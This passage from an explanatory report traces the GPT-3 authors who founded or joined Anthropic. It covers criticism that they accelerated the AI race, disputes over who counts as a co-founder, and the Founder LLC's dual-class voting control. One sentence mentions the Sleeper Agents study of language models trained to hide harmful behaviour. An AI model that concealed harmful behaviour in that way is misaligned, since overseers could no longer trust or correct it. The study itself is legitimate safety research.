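Years of shared work and friendship help to explain why the group could leave together, which is harder for colleagues who only share a complaint. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation Anthropic published in December 2024, the co-founders recalled that GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3 had brought them together. One called them "the blob of people that were making things work". Several had known each other for longer. Kaplan, who had grown bored with physics, joined after Amodei kept showing him results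 from AI models. Clark had left journalism for AI in 2016, even though people sent emails calling it the worst mistake of Clark's life. One co-founder said of the decision to leave OpenAI, "We just felt like it was our duty" (quoted in TeamDay's *Inside Anthropic*, 2024).

### The charge that the group sped up the race

Some people in the AI safety community think the founders worsened the danger they warned about. On this view, the founders scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3, published the methods for others to copy, and then started a company that competed with OpenAI to build still stronger models. The critics ask why the founders did so much to shorten the time for safety research if they wanted more of it.

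Hao's book contains some of the strongest evidence for this view. Microsoft was about to give OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best chips, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot for one model. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3. Some colleagues argued for scaling up more gradually, but Amodei insisted and the other leaders supported him. After the API launched, DeepMind put more resources into large language models, and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, urged its teams to pool their computing power for one giant model.

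The founders' first reply is that safety research needed stronger models. They wanted to use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. In the 2024 conversation, one co-founder called this "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier language models were not smart enough for it to work. Another said that the scaling research had begun within OpenAI's safety team, which hoped that forecasts of AI progress would persuade people to take the risks seriously. Amodei had already described the plan to use human feedback in 2019, when he told Hao that the team wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with".

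But this reply only justifies building a model good enough for the research. It is a weaker argument for building the largest possible model as quickly as possible, or for publishing the method. Amodei's case for speed depended on OpenAI using its lead to make models safer before releasing them, but he did not control releases.

The second reply is that a careful company at the frontier can influence the others. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. One example is its responsible scaling policy, which sets capability thresholds and requires stricter safety and security measures at each. The idea grew out of talks with the researcher Paul Christiano in late 2022 about whether to pause scaling at some point until certain safety problems were solved. Christiano developed it outside Anthropic because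 the founders thought competitors would be less likely to adopt a rival's plan.

It is harder to tell whether the race would have started anyway. The founders' defenders say that another company would soon have built something like GPT-3. Hao disagrees. Google's leaders did not follow Dean's advice, and Meta's refused similar requests until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. She concludes that other companies and investors held back large sums until then. This weakens both the claim that the race was inevitable and the claim that GPT-3 started it. OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly two years after the group had left, but ChatGPT depended on large language models and RLHF, both of which the group had helped to develop.

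Starting Anthropic probably added to the pressure. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens with the judgement that the boom in generative AI might have come later without the two companies' rivalry. Some former allies have turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". In November 2026, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against using AI to build stronger AI without human help. One was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September over safety concerns, much as the founders say they left OpenAI in 2020.

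## How many GPT-3 authors founded or joined Anthropic

Five, six or eight of the 31 GPT-3 authors founded Anthropic or joined it in its first year, depending on which people are included. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market flotation, refers to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and "our five other co-founders". Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, names the five as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Daniela Amodei and Olah were not GPT-3 authors, but the other five co-founders were. Including Benjamin Mann, whom many people also call a co-founder, makes six. Adding Tom Henighan and Amanda Askell, who joined in the first year, makes eight.

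| Who counts | GPT-3 authors | Share of the 31 authors | Share of the 63 credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders in the prospectus | 5 (Dario Amodei, Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish) | 16% | 32% |
| The seven and Mann | 6 | 19% | 40% |
| Everyone at Anthropic in its first year | 8 (adding Henighan and Askell) | 26% | 44% |

The last column uses the credits in the GPT-3 paper's contributions statement. Including Mann adds the most to the group's share of the GPT-3 work.

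*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), one of Anthropic's first papers, supports the count of eight. All eight are among its authors, including Henighan.

News coverage often gives the number of Anthropic co-founders, seven, instead of the number of GPT-3 authors who founded or joined the company. The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) describes the seven as former OpenAI employees, although Kaplan had been a consultant there.

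### Is Benjamin Mann a co-founder?

Anthropic gives two answers on whether Ben Mann is a founder. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, quotes a footnote on page 248 of the prospectus that describes Mann as "often referred to as a co-founder". According to the footnote, Mann has been part of Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, but the prospectus's other references to co-founders do not include him. He is also not part of the Founder LLC, the company through which the seven founders vote.

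Zara Stone of the *San Francisco Standard* reported the omission on the day Anthropic filed the prospectus. A spokesperson told the newspaper that Mann's role had not changed and that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

The company's earlier statements were inconsistent too. At a Bloomberg event in 2024, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had seven co-founders, and seven people took part in the co-founders' video conversation that December. Anthropic left Mann off the leadership page it created in August 2026, but it called him "cofounder Ben Mann" when it opened an office in Singapore on 14 October, 12 days before it filed the prospectus.

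Anthropic probably did not drop Mann from the list just before going public, because Amodei was already counting seven co-founders in 2024. That earlier count does not show that Mann played a smaller part in 2021. Someone who left OpenAI with the group and worked at the new company from its founding is a co-founder in the ordinary sense. The prospectus uses the word more narrowly, for seven people with particular rights. The ordinary sense is arguably more useful for a history of the GPT-3 authors, and by that definition six of them co-founded Anthropic.

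### How the founders' share works

In most companies each share carries one vote, so an investor's power depends on how many shares they own. Many technology companies instead have more than one class of stock, and their founders usually hold shares with extra votes. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class, according to data cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

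Anthropic's co-founders instead control a single share, the only one in Class F. It belongs to the Founder LLC and carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters that shareholders decide. It has no economic rights, and issuing new stock does not reduce its voting power. A vote works like this:

1. The seven members of the Founder LLC decide by majority how to use the share, so four of them are enough.
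2. The share then casts its entire 50.1% that way, including on behalf of members who disagreed.
3. Holders of Class A stock, the kind sold to the public, divide the remaining 49.9% among themselves. They lose even if they all vote against the founders.

Lichtenberg writes that if no majority of the co-founders agrees, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. This could happen if one co-founder left and the other six were evenly divided. Ordinary shareholders would then in effect decide the matter.

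The co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Each co-founder therefore owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, and the seven together own about 10%. *The Week*, citing *Forbes*, valued each stake at more than $20 billion after the flotation.

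Each of the seven has pledged to give away 80% of these holdings. They would then own about 2% of the company between them but still control more than half the vote. A co-founder can give away up to 98% and keep a say in the Founder LLC.

A member can lose that say by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to a Reuters story that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). The co-founders can also name successors, ranked in a confidential list. Lichtenberg writes that the Class F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. According to the Reuters story, successors count towards the three, in which case the arrangement could outlast the founders.

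### Limits on the founders' control

The seven control most of the shareholder vote, but holders of Class F and Class A stock together elect only three of Anthropic's seven directors. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of those seats, and Anthropic had not named the third director when Reuters saw the draft prospectus in September. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four directors through the only Class T share.

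In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run the company "indefinitely", with the trust taking over once enough of them leave.

Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warns investors that the structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. Wise objects that public shareholders cannot replace the founders and so have to take their suitability on faith.

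The arrangement spreads power more widely than one built around a single chief executive. Reuters contrasts it with SpaceX, whose IPO concentrated power in Elon Musk. Dario Amodei needs three other co-founders to win a vote, and four of them can outvote him. But this check comes only from within a close group, some of whom have known each other for more than a decade.

### Why the definition now matters

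Before 2026, whether Mann was a co-founder mattered mostly for credit. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve special shares for Amodei and "his six cofounders". This made the number of co-founders part of the plan for who would control the company.

GPT-3 authors have five of the seven votes in the Founder LLC, so any four of them can direct its share without Daniela Amodei or Olah. Those two would need at least two of the authors to vote with them. Adding Mann would have given the authors six votes out of eight and raised the number needed for a majority from four to five. It would also have made a four-to-four tie possible, and a tie would have passed the decision to ordinary shareholders.

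Mann's status probably affects other rights as well. Anthropic's employees, excluding "our co-founders," receive Class E stock, which has no economic rights and can vote only on limited matters. Since the prospectus does not count Mann as a co-founder, he is apparently eligible as an employee. For the same reason, the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stock does not bind him, though he may have made his own commitment.

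### Did other GPT-3 authors join later?

Eight GPT-3 authors founded or joined Anthropic in its first year, and later arrivals could raise the total. Daniel Ziegler, who helped build GPT-3's training infrastructure, is probably the ninth. He is an author of *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic-led study of language models trained to hide harmful behaviour. The paper also has authors from other organisations, so his authorship is good evidence that he moved, but not proof. Jeffrey Wu and Clemens Winter may also have moved, but they should not be counted without confirmation.

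Some of the best-known authors who stayed in 2020 left OpenAI later. Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, another company that presents safety as its purpose. Alec Radford left at the end of that year to do independent research. Of those who stayed longer, Nick Ryder appears in OpenAI's credits for GPT-4, released in 2023, and Mark Chen became the company's chief research officer in March 2025.

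### Where the eight are now

At least six of the eight still worked at Anthropic in October 2026: Mann and the five authors in the Founder LLC. Members of the LLC can lose their place in it if they quit Anthropic.

Dario Amodei is chief executive and sits on the board. Brown, who worked on GPT-3's infrastructure, is chief compute officer. Mann leads Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm, with Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger.

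The evidence for the next three posts is weaker. Komo's *anthropic leadership*, a third-party directory page, lists Kaplan as chief science officer, McCandlish as chief architect and Clark as policy lead. It also lists Olah with Mann as an "early-team" member, although Olah is one of the seven co-founders, so its other titles may be unreliable too.

Askell became known for leading work on the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Askell's and Henighan's exact posts in late 2026 are unconfirmed.

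### All 31 authors

The table lists the eight first, then the others alphabetically. "Unknown" in the third column means it is unconfirmed whether the person later moved to Anthropic. The years in the last column show how old the information is.

| Author | Post in 2020 | At Anthropic | Latest confirmed affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | First year | Anthropic, chief executive (2026) |
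| Amanda Askell | Research scientist, evaluation | First year | Anthropic; current post unknown |
| Tom Brown | Researcher, efficient scaling | First year | Anthropic, chief compute officer (2026) |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | First year | Anthropic (2026); policy lead, according to Komo |
| Tom Henighan | Research engineer, generative models | First year | Anthropic (2021); current post unknown |
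| Jared Kaplan | Professor, Johns Hopkins; OpenAI consultant | First year | Anthropic (2026); chief science officer, according to Komo |
| Benjamin Mann | Software engineer, data and infrastructure | First year | Anthropic Labs, co-lead (2026) |
| Sam McCandlish | Team leader, science of scaling | First year | Anthropic (2026); chief architect, according to Komo |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Policy researcher, fairness and bias | Unknown | OpenAI (2020) |
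| Christopher Berner | Head of compute | Unknown | OpenAI (2020) |
| Mark Chen | Research scientist, generative models | Not as of 2025 | OpenAI, chief research officer (2025) |
| Benjamin Chess | Engineering manager, supercomputing | Unknown | OpenAI (2020) |
| Rewon Child | Formerly on OpenAI's Algorithms team | Unknown | Unknown |
| Prafulla Dhariwal | Research scientist, generative models | Unknown | OpenAI (2020) |
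| Scott Gray | Research engineer, low-level software | Unknown | OpenAI (2020) |
| Ariel Herbert-Voss | Research scientist; PhD student, Harvard | Unknown | OpenAI and Harvard (2020) |
| Christopher Hesse | Engineer, research tools | Unknown | OpenAI (2020) |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy manager | Unknown | OpenAI (2020) |
| Mateusz Litwin | Software engineer, supercomputing | Unknown | OpenAI (2020) |
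| Arvind Neelakantan | Researcher, language and reasoning | Unknown | OpenAI (2020) |
| Alec Radford | Researcher, generative models | Unknown | Independent (2024) |
| Aditya Ramesh | Researcher, language and vision | Unknown | OpenAI (2020) |
| Nick Ryder | Researcher, systems and scaling | Unknown | OpenAI (2023) |
| Girish Sastry | Policy researcher, capabilities and misuse | Unknown | OpenAI (2020) |
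| Pranav Shyam | Researcher, unsupervised learning | Unknown | OpenAI (2020) |
| Eric Sigler | Software engineer, supercomputing | Unknown | OpenAI (2020) |
| Melanie Subbiah | Formerly at OpenAI; PhD student, Columbia | Unknown | Columbia (2020) |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | Not as of 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, co-founder (2024) |
| Clemens Winter | Research engineer, distributed systems | Unknown | OpenAI (2020) |
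| Jeffrey Wu | Researcher, learning from humans | Unknown | OpenAI (2020) |
| Daniel Ziegler | Research engineer, AI alignment | Probably by 2024 | Probably Anthropic (2024) |
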